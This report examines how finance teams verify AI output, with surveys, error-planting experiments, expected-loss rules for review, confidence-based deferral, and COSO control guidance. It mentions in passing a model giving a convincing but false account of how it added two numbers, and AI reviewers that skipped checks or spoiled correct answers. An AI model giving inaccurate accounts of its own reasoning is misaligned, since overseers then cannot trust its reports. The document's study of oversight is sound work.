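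Still, weaker checking combined with more requests for a second check should worry a finance department. Two reviewers who each independently catch 70% of errors will together miss only 9%. But if the first passes the work on unread and the second assumes the first has read it, the company may catch fewer errors than it would with one careful reviewer. Krass reports that 98% of the control group asked for another review when it was free, but only 45% did when it was costly.

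The experiment tested labels, so it doesn't show whether a model's own errors are harder to find than a person's. They might well be, since a model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong figure as easily as for a right one.

### How much time checking takes

Finance leaders surveyed for Datarails estimated that finance teams spend 26% of the working week verifying or correcting AI output, ITPro reports. The research firm Global Surveyz ran the survey in July 2026. All 270 respondents worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees and $100 million in revenue, according to CFO Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List*. Two-thirds said their most common frustration was a confident answer based on incorrect data.

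A larger survey had similar results. IT-Online's *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (2026) describes research for Sage, which sells accounting software, among more than 2,000 senior finance decision-makers. They reported spending an average of nearly 13 hours a week checking AI output, and 19% reported 30 hours or more. Thirty hours is three-quarters of a working week, so the 19% figure is hard to believe. Some respondents probably included work they would have done anyway, such as reviewing the monthly accounts.

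All of these figures are the leaders' own estimates, and both sponsors sell products that promise to reduce the burden. The surveys also measure hours rather than errors found, so a team could spend 26% of its week correcting the wording of commentary without checking any figures against the ledger.

In the Datarails survey, 56% of leaders said that team members had received materially different outputs from the same prompt and data. That figure doesn't measure how often answers varied. Some variation is normal, but if two people ask for March revenue and get different amounts, at least one amount is wrong. Two different explanations of why margins fell could both be reasonable, or both be wrong.

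Some errors evidently reach company boards uncorrected. Compare the Cloud's *A Quarter of Finance Executives Have Watched AI Errors Reach Their Boards* reports a survey by Workiva, which sells reporting software. The figure in the title comes from executives' recollections and doesn't show whether reviewers missed those errors or nobody reviewed the documents.

### What makes a review real

A reviewer can catch a model's error only by reaching a different answer and being able to act on it. A signature doesn't show that either condition was met, and a review without enough time usually produces little more than a signature. In the planted-error experiment, managers had an average of four minutes per document if they wanted to finish all five. If a board paper has 40 figures and each takes three minutes to trace to its source, tracing them all takes two hours. A reviewer with 20 minutes can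 trace six or seven and must take the rest on trust, so the sign-off should list the figures traced. Which figures to trace depends on how much harm an error in each would do.

Researchers at the University of Bath suggest, though they haven't measured it, that managers are most likely to rely on a model instead of their own thinking when they are under intense time pressure. Finance managers face that kind of pressure at month-end.

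The reviewer must also know enough to recognise the error. In the ACCA and CA ANZ survey, 72% of respondents reported basic or no generative AI skills, according to Asianet Newsable's *93% of Finance Pros Doubt AI Insights, Urge Better Governance*. Training in the tools would help them anticipate errors such as an invented figure or one from the wrong period. But finding the law firm's misclassified $23,500 in APEX-Accounting required knowing how recoverable costs work.

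When Sage asked which skills matter most in a finance leader hired today, respondents valued risk, governance and decision judgement nearly twice as highly as deep technical accounting. A department that hired all its reviewers on that basis might have nobody who could spot a wrong accounting treatment. The problem could grow if software takes over the routine entries that junior accountants now learn from. MIT Sloan lists as an open question how firms should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI.

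Even a knowledgeable reviewer needs the ledger, invoices and contracts to check a model's answer, because a summary by the model will leave out whatever it missed. Checking takes longer when these records are scattered. In the Datarails survey, 76% of leaders with data in disconnected systems said that checking took more than a quarter of their time.

A model's explanation is a poor substitute for checking its answer. In Sage's survey, 71% said they would reject a tool that was 99% accurate if it could not explain its answers. This shows that buyers want explanations, but not that explanations help them find errors. An explanation can be convincing and false, like Claude's account of how it added two numbers. A link to the invoice is more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, because the reviewer can open the invoice and check the answer against it.

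Reviewers should also form their own view before they see the model's. For a forecast, they can take five minutes to write down a rough estimate and its main assumptions. In the manufacturer's case, the model forecast £150,000 of cash at the end of December if the company bought the new machine. A reviewer who had heard about the steel supplier's longer payment terms would have estimated £270,000. The £120,000 difference is exactly the cost of one month's steel, which would have led the reviewer to the payment terms missing from the model's forecast. Someone who saw the £150,000 first might have checked the subtraction, found it correct and stopped.

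The Nvidia experiment gives reason not to expect too much from making a forecast before consulting a model. Every participant made a private forecast before consulting ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group still revised theirs upwards and became less accurate. The experiment had no group without a first forecast, so making one may have prevented an even larger shift. A stricter rule, which the experiment didn't test, might work better. It would let reviewers change their estimate only if they could name the fact that changed their mind and find it in the records. For example, a reviewer could add £40,000 to December payroll for bonuses after seeing the bonus schedule, but couldn't change the estimate just because the model's analysis seemed thorough.

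Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reject the work. An analyst who finds a problem an hour before the board meeting must be able to hold the paper back, even if the CFO likes its recommendation. In the Datarails survey, 76% of leaders felt high or very high pressure to implement AI fully in finance. Under such pressure, a reviewer who keeps sending work back can seem to be obstructing the project, and it becomes easier to approve a doubtful figure.

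A company can test its reviews by repeating the planted-error experiment on its own staff. It puts known errors into copies of old reports, gives the reports to the usual reviewers with the usual deadline, and counts how many errors they find. The errors should include a wrong accounting treatment and an unsupported explanation as well as altered digits, or the test will measure only the part of the job that software already does well. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Even with that range, the result is better evidence of whether reviews work than the number of hours reviewers spent.

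## When does a recommendation need human verification?

A person should verify a recommendation when the loss the check is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the check. By that test, a $300 review of a forecast for a lender is usually worth it and a $40 review of internal draft commentary usually isn't, even if the model is equally likely to be wrong in both. Some outputs, such as figures an executive certifies and irreversible payments, need human verification regardless of this test.

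### Weighing the loss against the cost

The calculation needs four quantities. The chance that the output contains a consequential error, one that would change a decision or otherwise cost the company money, is p. The chance that a review catches the error is d, which a company can estimate by planting errors in old reports. The loss the error would cause is L, and the cost of the review, mostly the reviewer's time, is c.

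Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A review costs c and leaves the errors it misses, so the expected total becomes c + p × (1 − d) × L. The review is the cheaper choice when

c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

The table applies this to two cases, with figures invented for illustration. A loan covenant is a condition in a loan contract, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings.

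| | Forecast behind a loan covenant | Internal draft commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a consequential error (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that review catches it (d) | 70% | 70% |
| Loss from the error (L) | $200,000 | $500 |
| Expected loss prevented (p × d × L) | $7,000 | $17.50 |
| Cost of review (c) | $300 | $40 |
| Error rate at which review breaks even (c ÷ (d × L)) | 0.21% | 11.4% |

Human review of the commentary wouldn't be worth its cost even with a perfect reviewer, because it would prevent only $25 of expected loss. The commentary should still go through the automatic tie-outs, which cost almost nothing per figure. Human review becomes worthwhile if someone pastes the commentary into a board paper, because it pays for itself once an error would cost more than about $1,140.

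Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives almost the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The rule is a confidence threshold that depends on the loss, the review cost and the errors left after review, so no single threshold suits every field in a document. The paper is theoretical and does not test any system.

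### When nobody knows the error rate

A team with a new tool rarely knows p, and published benchmarks are a poor guide to it because their tasks differ from the team's. The team can still calculate the break-even rate and judge whether p could plausibly be lower. For the covenant forecast, skipping review is justified only if the model makes a consequential error less than once in about 467 forecasts. No published test of forecasting or accounting work has shown an error rate close to that low, so the team should review the forecast without waiting for a better estimate of p.

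A team needs evidence before it drops a review, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a team has checked n outputs and found no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n. Lonkar calculates that showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 clean items. For the draft commentary, 25 clean drafts would be enough to show that the error rate is below 11.4%. The covenant forecast would need about 1,400 clean forecasts, which would take more than a century at one a month.

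These numbers hold only if each item is an independent trial. Lonkar warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as independent, and 25 commentaries written from one ledger with one prompt are not independent either.

Overestimating a language model's accuracy is usually worse than underestimating it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a checker who needs five minutes on average to find an error. A checker who thinks the language model is ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A checker who underestimates its accuracy by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. The exact figures depend on the paper's assumption about how quickly checking finds errors.

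Lijo also tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. The prompt set the time lost at three minutes per lookup and ten hours per missed error. A planted error appeared in 30% of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference.

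The experiment covered 40 briefs and one reviewer model, so it doesn't show how people behave, but it is a good reason to leave a supplier's accuracy claim out of the instructions given to checking software.

While p is unknown, a company can also keep L small. In IT-Online's *Get governance right before scaling AI* (2026), Alex Levine of the research firm Gartner advises CFOs to start with work where errors are visible and reversible, and to avoid regulatory reporting. He also recommends logging every failure. If the team counts correct outputs too, it could eventually estimate p from its own records.

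### When reviewers miss most errors

If d is only 10%, the covenant review still pays for itself by preventing $1,000 of expected loss, but $9,000 remains, compared with $3,000 when d is 70%. A review can therefore be worth doing even if the forecast is still unsafe to rely on afterwards.

The remedy is often a different check, because d depends on the type of error. Suppose the most likely error in the covenant forecast is that it includes a customer contract that ended last week. Tracing figures to the ledger for an hour would almost certainly miss it, while a ten-minute call to the sales director would probably catch it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models early checks as catching the obvious errors, while deeper checks, such as independent recalculation or asking an expert, cost more. The team can apply the rule to each extra check. In the covenant case, each percentage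 point added to d is worth $100, so a second check costing $300 is worthwhile if it raises d by more than three points.

A review can also make answers less accurate. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) compared two language models that scored the same on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. After each reviewed a third model's answers, the totals differed by 51 correct answers. One reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, corrected 98 errors but changed 122 correct answers into wrong ones, so the number of correct answers fell from 786 to 762.

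If h is the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct output, and a spoiled output costs as much as any other error, the rule becomes:

[p × d − (1 − p) × h] × L > c

For Haiku's reviews, the part in brackets is negative, so no loss would be large enough to justify them. The covenant review would cost more than it saves if reviewers spoiled more than about 3.5% of correct forecasts. Human reviewers may spoil correct forecasts less often than Haiku did. A company can check this by including correct reports in its planted-error test and counting the unnecessary changes.

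### One fault in many outputs

The rule treats each output separately, so it understates the value of review when many outputs share a template, a prompt or a table of account codes. Suppose a company produces 200 commentaries a month from one template, and there is a 2% chance each month that a fault in the template makes all of them compare costs with the wrong budget. If each faulty commentary costs the company $500, that fault would cost $100,000.

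Reading one commentary before the batch goes out still costs $40. If the reader has a 70% chance of noticing the fault, the first reading prevents 2% × 70% × $100,000, or $1,400, of expected loss. A second reading helps only if the first missed the fault, so it is worth $420, a third $126 and a fourth about $38. Each reading also prevents $17.50 of expected loss from isolated errors, so only the first four are worth their cost.

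This assumes that each reading is an independent chance to catch the fault, but one person who doesn't know which budget is correct could miss it 200 times. It may be better to have someone check the template itself before its first use and again whenever the model, prompt or account codes change.

### What the rule leaves out

Expected loss is an average, so it doesn't show how large a loss could be. A 1% chance of losing $20 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $200,000, but losing $20 million might bankrupt the company. As well as calculating the expected loss, a company needs to require human approval for all payments, share issues and other acts that are hard to undo.

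A company also cannot use the rule to decide whether to meet a legal duty. The CFO of an American listed company must certify its quarterly report however low p is. Knowing about an error also matters because, as Mondaq's *new sec release on materiality in financial statements* explains, an intentional misstatement may break American record-keeping law even if it is immaterial. The rule can help a team decide where to look for errors, but the team cannot use it to justify leaving an error it has found.

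L is also hard to estimate from the size of an error alone. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission consider a company whose net income is overstated by 4%. Its managers and auditors call the error immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff accept 5% as a starting point but reject relying on it alone, because a smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed earnings forecast, affects compliance with a loan covenant or increases managers' bonuses. Companies must consider errors both individually and together.

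A small forecast error can matter more than a large one if the company is close to a covenant limit. Suppose a company has debt of $14.9 million and its lender allows no more than three times annual earnings. Forecast earnings of $5 million give a ratio of 2.98. If the forecast is $50,000 too high, an error of 1%, the true ratio is 3.01 and the company will breach the covenant. A company with the same forecast earnings but only $5 million of debt could overstate earnings by $500,000 and still be far below the limit. A rule that requires review only for errors above 5% of earnings would flag the second error but miss the first, which hides a breach.

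How close the company is to breaching a covenant therefore matters as much as the penalty. IAS Plus' *Materiality practice statement* describes a similar approach to disclosure in a draft statement from the body that sets international accounting standards. Under the draft, information about a covenant would not be material if a breach was only a remote possibility, however serious its consequences.

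The SEC staff's bulletin concerns published accounts and is guidance, not law. Its list is still a useful set of questions to ask before estimating L for a forecast or a board paper.

### Four levels of authority

The same mistake costs more when fewer people stand between the model and the money. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén, CFO of the software company Aptitude, separates analysing data, making a recommendation, preparing an entry for a person to approve, and acting alone. These are reasonable checks for each:

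| Level | Source and calculation | Assumptions and missing context | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing, such as explaining a freight overrun | Software traces and recalculates every figure | Do the invoices support the stated cause? Did anything unusual happen that month? | The analyst who will use the explanation |
| Recommending, such as delaying a purchase | The same, plus the date of each balance and the forecasting method's past accuracy | Which objective, alternatives or unwritten agreements did the model lack? | Someone who knows the business, before the CFO decides |
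| Preparing an entry for approval | Amount, account and month agree with the invoice or contract | Which accounting policy applies? Is the entry already in the ledger? | An accountant who did not set up the tool |
| Acting, such as paying a supplier | Software matches the amount, recipient and bank account to the approved invoice | Has anything changed since approval, such as a dispute or new bank details? | A person with authority over payments, before the money moves |

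Judgements that depend on context the software lacks are the hardest to delegate to it. An executive at Spendesk, which sells spending software, gives an example in TechRadar's *Why human judgement still matters in AI-powered finance*. A jump in supplier costs may look like a contract problem when it follows from a change of strategy that managers agreed in a meeting.

Paqvalén wants to be able to trace each entry to the transaction and accounting rule behind it, and to reverse mistakes. Dean Quiambao of the accounting firm Armanino says that the people who configure a tool should not approve its accounting results.

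Payments need the strictest limits. Irina Berkon, CFO of the blockchain company Metallicus, would let an agent prepare or start a payment request but not approve and execute it. She points out that a second agent may not be an independent check if it shares the first one's permissions or weaknesses. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, some CFOs tie each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account so an agent can't alter the payment afterwards.

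### Letting software choose the doubtful cases

A company can save reviewers' time by having software accept answers with high confidence scores (selective prediction) and send the rest to a person (deferral). The right cut-off depends on the costs of a wrong answer and a deferral. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) sets the cost of a correct answer at 0, a deferral at 1 and a wrong answer at 5. Accepting an answer then costs 5 × (1 − confidence) on average, which is less than the cost of deferring only when confidence is above 80%. With the figures used earlier, the cut-off would be about 89% for the draft commentary and 99.8% for the covenant forecast.

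Using a confidence score to decide which answers need human review works only if the score predicts whether an answer is correct, and a model's own estimate often doesn't. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), scores from a component trained to predict errors allowed 62% of answers to be accepted, with 95% accuracy among those accepted. At the same accuracy, scores from a language model acting as judge allowed only 0.5% to be accepted, and the answering model's own scores allowed none.

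Two models with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. For each system, the study chose the policy that met a reliability target with the least human review, then tested that policy on new cases. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The work was clinical and the target was far too low for a ledger, but a finance team could use the same procedure to choose between two tools.

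*VERA-8B* (2026) describes a model that assesses audit risk from company filings. The model handled 258 of 310 filings automatically and sent the other 52 to people. It got five of the 258 wrong, an error rate of 1.94%. It was correct about all 182 filings in which it reported no risk, so the five errors were apparently among the other 76, an error rate of nearly 7%. The system also failed its developers' own test for a reliability guarantee, and they did not issue one.

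An average can hide much worse results for rare cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) studies conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. In one of the paper's 15 datasets, 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, so a system could call every transaction legitimate and be right 99.8% of the time. Across the datasets, the method's sets sometimes included the right answer for fewer than 1% of the rare cases, even though the method met its overall target. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised coverage of the rare class by 61.7 percentage points on average. The paper did not test language models, but a finance team can make the same mistake by choosing one confidence threshold for all its transactions.

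### Testing the items nobody reviews

Auditors have long accepted that they can't examine everything. The American standard on audit sampling is *AS 2315*, issued by the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Under this standard, an auditor who cannot accept any uncertainty must examine all the data, but this is seldom necessary. The PCAOB justifies sampling by comparing the time and cost of a full examination with the consequences of a wrong decision. The review rule uses the same comparison.

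A finance team can start by checking every item above a certain value. If 1% of rows are wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of errors and each check costs $3.50, review saves more than it costs, on average, for rows where an error would cost more than $500. But a value threshold misses a $50,000 invoice entered as $50. Checking the ledger alone won't find an invoice that nobody entered, so some tests have to start from the invoices or bank statements.

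In exception review, software flags unusual items and a person checks only those. In CFO Upside's *Can AI Keep Its Time-Saving Promise to CFOs?*, Alyona Mysko, a former CFO who now runs the software company Fuelfinance, describes checking 10 rows instead of 3,000. She doesn't say how many errors are in the other 2,990.

To estimate how many unflagged rows are wrong, the team should draw a random sample of them and check it as carefully as the flagged ones. Neither the tool nor the reviewer should choose the sample. If 100 rows are all correct, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the unflagged rows are wrong, which could still mean almost 90 errors. Checking 25 rows a month gives a sample of 300 in a year. If all 300 are correct and the tool and the data haven't changed, the limit falls to 1%. If the sample does contain an error, the team should work out why the tool missed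 it and search the other unflagged rows for the same fault.

Checking a larger sample doesn't help when a reviewer sees an error and fails to recognise it. The PCAOB's standard separates this risk from the risk that the sample was unrepresentative. The only way to measure how often reviewers miss errors they see is to plant some and count how many they catch.

### Should a person check everything?

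There is a good case for checking everything while a tool is new, because nobody yet knows p, the tool may fail in unfamiliar ways, and the CFO must answer for the result. Aaron Levine, CFO of the budgeting-software company Prophix, told CFO Upside that a person still approves every action his team's agents take in forecasting, which keeps the process auditable. Paqvalén also wants a person to approve every entry that AI prepares before he considers giving it more autonomy.

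Mysko replies that a company gains nothing if its staff now check every line they used to do themselves. Garner Health, a healthcare company with nearly 750 employees, has seven people in accounting and planning. Its CFO, Jake Shuster, uses Claude for work ranging from bank reconciliations to forecasts. A team of seven would struggle to redo all of that work by hand.

These are accounts of what a few companies do, and Paqvalén, Mysko and Aaron Levine all work for firms that sell finance software. None of the accounts includes the number of errors that got through.

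Full checking can remove the benefit if a check takes about as long as the work. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. Lijo calculates that reviewing every GPT-5 draft could make the work at most 3.6 times faster. If experts had to redo every draft that wasn't better than their own work, the work would be only 1.12 times faster. The review time was measured during grading, so a review that traces every figure could take longer. Mysko's objection is strongest for work such as matching bank transactions, where checking a row takes about as long as matching it.

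Approving everything does not require checking every line. For example, a manager can approve a reconciliation of 3,000 rows after examining 10 exceptions and a random sample of 25, as long as the record shows that the manager checked only those items.

Checking everything also takes time from more important reviews. Reading all 200 commentaries in the earlier example would cost $8,000 a month. Reading only the first four would save $7,840, enough to pay for 26 reviews, at $300 each, of forecasts and recommendations the company is about to act on.

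## Which internal controls suit these tools?

A tool that produces a monthly cash forecast for the board needs different controls from one that posts thousands of ledger entries. The fullest guidance on both comes from COSO, an American body whose framework many companies use to assess their controls over financial reporting. Most of the advice will be familiar to accountants. The guidance is voluntary, and COSO reports no test of whether it reduces errors.

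### What COSO published

In February 2026, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) published advice on applying its 2013 framework to generative AI. Companies use that framework more often than any other to evaluate control over financial reporting, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. Five professional associations for accountants, finance executives and internal auditors sponsor COSO, which commissioned the advice from three professors, a managing director at the audit firm EY and a finance director at Meta.

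*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the framework's five components: who is in charge, what could go wrong, what the company does about it, what information people receive, and how the company finds out whether its controls still work. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't update the framework, require specific controls or list every risk.

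Its main principle is that companies should treat outputs as "claims requiring validation". A forecast that a company will have £150,000 in the bank at the end of December therefore needs evidence, however confident the wording. Emett and colleagues also want companies to ask first whether they need a language model at all, because ordinary software is sometimes more reliable. Rent and payroll dates in a cash forecast, for example, only need a schedule.

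The guidance sorts uses by what the tool does, since product names change too quickly. These are the eight types, with examples from a finance department:

| Type of use | Example |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading the amount and due date from an invoice |
| Data transformation and integration | Combining ledgers that use different account codes |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching supplier invoices to purchase orders |
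| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Running reconciliations and assigning the follow-up work |
| Judgment, forecasting, and insight generation | Forecasting cash or recommending a purchase |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Scanning expense claims for anomalies |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarising a new accounting rule |
| Human–AI collaboration | Drafting commentary with a chat assistant |

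One cash forecast can involve several of these types. A tool may extract payment terms from contracts, combine them with the ledger, make the forecast and summarise it for the board. KPMG warns that a company that looks at each type separately can miss errors in the handoffs between them, such as a file losing its last 50 rows on the way to the model.

### Controls for forecasts and advice

Every tool needs a named owner who has the authority to change it and is responsible for its results. For forecasts and advice, Emett and colleagues add that a qualified person should review every material output, and that the company should decide in advance who signs off on which decisions.

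The company validates a forecast by requiring citations for material outputs, testing the method against past results and comparing it with a challenger model, a second model that does the same job. It also varies the main assumptions to see how much the forecast changes. If reviewers disagree, it records the dissent. This takes little effort but is easy to overlook, and without it a board that sees only the agreed forecast can't know, for example, that the sales director expected a large customer to leave.

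The company has to choose its own thresholds. In one of the guidance's examples, a company retrains a sales-forecasting model or returns to an earlier version when the error exceeds a set tolerance for two periods in a row. If a sound model stays within the tolerance in 80% of months, and the months are independent, it still has about a 32% chance of triggering this rule at some point in a year. A model that has gone wrong stays in use for at least two months. A company could add a second trigger, such as any single error large enough to hide a breach of its minimum cash balance.

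The evidence for a decision goes into a memo that names the sources, the model version and the known limitations. The company keeps the prompts as well. Afterwards, it compares each forecast with the actual result, investigates large differences and has someone independent challenge the method. The guidance suggests this measure of accuracy:

mean absolute percentage error = average of (|actual − forecast| ÷ actual) × 100%

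Percentage error works well for sales but badly for cash balances, which can come close to zero. An error of £50,000 is 10% of a £500,000 balance but 200% of a £25,000 balance. A finance team would do better to measure cash errors in pounds and compare them with how far the balance is above the company's minimum.

### Why automatic postings need different controls

A correct match between an invoice and a purchase order exists today, and someone can find it by redoing the work. Nobody can do that for December's cash in October. Postings also arrive in such numbers that no one will read them all, so the controls have to decide which ones a person sees. The guidance's two lists differ accordingly:

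| | Forecasts and advice | Automatic postings and reconciliations |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Qualified reviewers approve material outputs | Each role has defined posting rights |
| Validation | Citations, tests on past periods, a challenger model | Staff periodically redo reconciliations by hand |
| Threshold | Who must sign off which decision | How confident the tool must be to post without a person |
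| Evidence | Memo with sources, model version and limitations | Full trail of unattended postings, with a reason for each override |
| Monitoring | Forecasts against actual results | Trends in errors and reversals, and the age of unresolved exceptions |

A posting tool's settings need particular protection, because one wrong setting affects every later entry. Emett and colleagues want companies to lock the settings and require more than one person to approve a change. In their example, a wrong currency setting made a tool reject valid matches between group companies and delayed the close by two days. The company then started checking its exchange rates automatically every morning.

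Older controls still matter. In another case from the guidance, a tool estimated unbilled costs from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the tool stopped recording the monthly cost. The team found the omission through its ordinary month-end variance analysis and then added an alert for changes in billing patterns.

### One cash forecast, from the data to the board paper

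In the manufacturer's case, the model forecast a bank balance of £150,000 at the end of December, below the £250,000 minimum, because its data had the steel supplier's old 60-day payment terms instead of the new 90-day ones. The guidance describes almost the same case, in which a model distorted a cash forecast by using payment terms from an old contract. That company now requires its models to take payment terms from a current, vetted store of contracts.

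That control alone would not have helped the manufacturer, because nobody had recorded the new terms. The following controls would have helped. All the details are invented.

The treasury manager is responsible for the forecast. A systems accountant sets up the tool, and the financial controller reviews its output. On 8 October, software copies the approved data into a locked folder: the bank balance, the ledger, unpaid invoices, the budget and a list of supplier terms. The model can read only that folder and can't write to the ledger.

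The tool saves the exact prompt, the model's version and settings, the names and dates of the files, and the full answer. If someone later asks why the October forecast was £150,000, the team can see what the model received. The team also needs the original answer, because rerunning the saved prompt may produce a different one.

Ordinary code then runs four checks. The opening balance must agree with the reconciled bank balance. Each month's opening cash plus receipts less payments must equal its closing cash. Every scheduled payment for rent, payroll and loans must appear once in the month of the schedule. And the purchasing manager must have confirmed the largest suppliers' terms within the past 30 days. Anything that fails goes into an exception log with the name of the person who dealt with it:

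| Exception | Action | Effect on December's closing cash |
|---|---|---|
| The budget file did not open, so the tool stopped | The treasury manager restored access and ran the forecast again | None, since the first run produced no forecast |
| December's rent appears in November | The treasury manager found that the landlord's bill is due on 30 November | None |
| Nobody has confirmed the steel supplier's terms since March | The purchasing manager reported the new 90-day terms | £120,000 higher |

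With the new terms in the approved list, the model forecasts £270,000. The controller, who wrote down a rough estimate before opening the file, reviews the forecast. In her sign-off, she lists the figures she traced, the differences she investigated and what she concluded about each. She also notes that the team's past forecasts for three months ahead missed by £60,000 on average. The new forecast is only £20,000 above the minimum, so the company could easily fall below it.

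The board paper should include that fact, along with the £270,000, the average miss, the assumption about steel payments and the controller's name. It should also set out the board's choice, which is either to accept a temporary shortfall or to arrange a loan before ordering the machine. Saying only that cash would stay above the minimum would report the forecast accurately but mislead the board about the decision it has to make.

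In November, the vendor replaces the model. The recorded version no longer matches the approved one, so the tool stops until the team retests it. The treasury manager runs October's saved data through the new version five times. If the old version's five answers all fell between £265,000 and £275,000 and the new version's fall between £320,000 and £330,000, the difference is more than ordinary variation. The team also feeds in files with known faults, such as a missing budget or an invoice in dollars, to see whether the model still reports them.

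Passing these tests doesn't show that the new version forecasts well. To check that, the team has to repeat its backtest, and it may have to run both versions side by side for a while. Some vendors may withdraw the old version too quickly for this. Emett and colleagues suggest that vendors may need to be required to notify customers of changes, and a company could ask in the same contract for a period of access to both versions.

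### Why the person who sets up the tool should not approve its work

Suppose the systems accountant mistakenly believes that the steel supplier is still paid after 60 days and writes this into the prompt. When he reviews the forecast, he thinks the December payment is correct because he still holds the same belief. The controller might at least ask where the 60 days came from.

He also has a reason to judge the tool leniently. If he chose it and promised that it would save time, a long exception log looks like his failure. He could shorten the log by lowering the confidence level required for the tool to post an entry. The monthly report would then show fewer exceptions, even though the entries were no better. A dishonest employee with access to payment settings could do more harm, and under the guidance, companies should consider the risk of fraud through malicious configuration changes.

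Even with the two jobs separated, the systems accountant can take part in the review, because he knows why the tool behaves as it does and can help explain an odd result. But someone else should decide whether the result is good enough. Similarly, the person who adjusted the prompt for the new model should not decide whether it passed the November retest.

### What British companies have in place

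The FRC's survey of early 2026 asked the 70 respondents who were using or piloting generative AI in corporate reporting which governance measures they had. Pairing the labels and percentages in the regulator's chart in order gives these results:

| Measure | In place | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for safe and responsible use | 73% | 11% |
| Approved list of tools | 71% | 13% |
| Documentation requirements | 61% | 13% |
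| Training requirements for staff | 54% | 21% |
| Mandatory human review of outputs | 47% | 17% |
| Clear accountability for AI-assisted outputs | 40% | 26% |
| Discussing or testing use with internal auditors | 33% | 33% |
| Discussing use with external auditors | 21% | 40% |
| Giving auditors controlled access to tools, logs or outputs | 17% | 37% |

The FRC's own account of the survey gives the share of respondents with mandatory human review as 44%, not 47%. The difference is about two respondents, and on either figure fewer than half required it. Some of the others probably review everything anyway, but without a rule, review is the first step staff skip when the close runs late.

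Companies seem to have found it easier to write a policy than to decide who is responsible for a tool's output. Of all 103 respondents, 45% said that underdeveloped governance or unclear accountability held back their use of the tools "very much", and slightly more said the same of hallucinations.

Of the respondents using generative AI, 91% use versions made for businesses, but 24% also use public tools, which the FRC thinks could increase cyber and data risks. Companies may approve some public tools, so this use doesn't necessarily break their rules. Interviewees also described AI features inside existing reporting software that some teams use automatically and others switch off, and a list of approved chat assistants wouldn't cover these. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026), which represents American audit firms, calls such features "invisible AI" and warns that they may influence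 a company's reporting.

### What auditors accept as evidence of a review

A click on an approval button records only a name and a time. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, warned auditors about relying on such records long before language models. *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (PCAOB, 2012) reports that inspectors found auditors did too little to test management reviews, including monthly comparisons of budgets with actual results. A PCAOB staff alert (2013) then covered the testing of such reviews.

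According to a summary of the alert from the CAQ (2019), checking that a reviewer signed off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control works. Asking managers whether they did the review is not enough either. Auditors typically look at how the reviewer identified and investigated significant differences and what they concluded. They also consider the reviewer's competence and authority, how often the review takes place and what information it uses.

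By that standard, the manufacturer's exception log and the controller's notes are worth much more than her signature. They show that she investigated a £120,000 difference, and they record why the forecast changed. An auditor might not ask for them, since a cash forecast often falls outside the audit. The audit does cover the forecast if the directors use it to support a statement in the annual accounts that the company can keep trading.

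Emett and colleagues say the amount of evidence a company needs depends on whether management relies on the model. Management does so when the model's output forms part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works. An example of reliance is a manager approving a posting solely from the output of a tool that matches entries to documents. The company then has to keep the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose any sample, show how it resolved exceptions and retain enough evidence that the control worked. If a person redoes "all or a sample" of the matches, this counts as non-reliance, and the company may need less evidence.

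Checking a sample may not be enough to show that a company doesn't rely on the tool. Someone who redoes 25 matches out of 3,000 still depends on the tool for the other 2,975. A cautious company would treat this as reliance and keep the full record.

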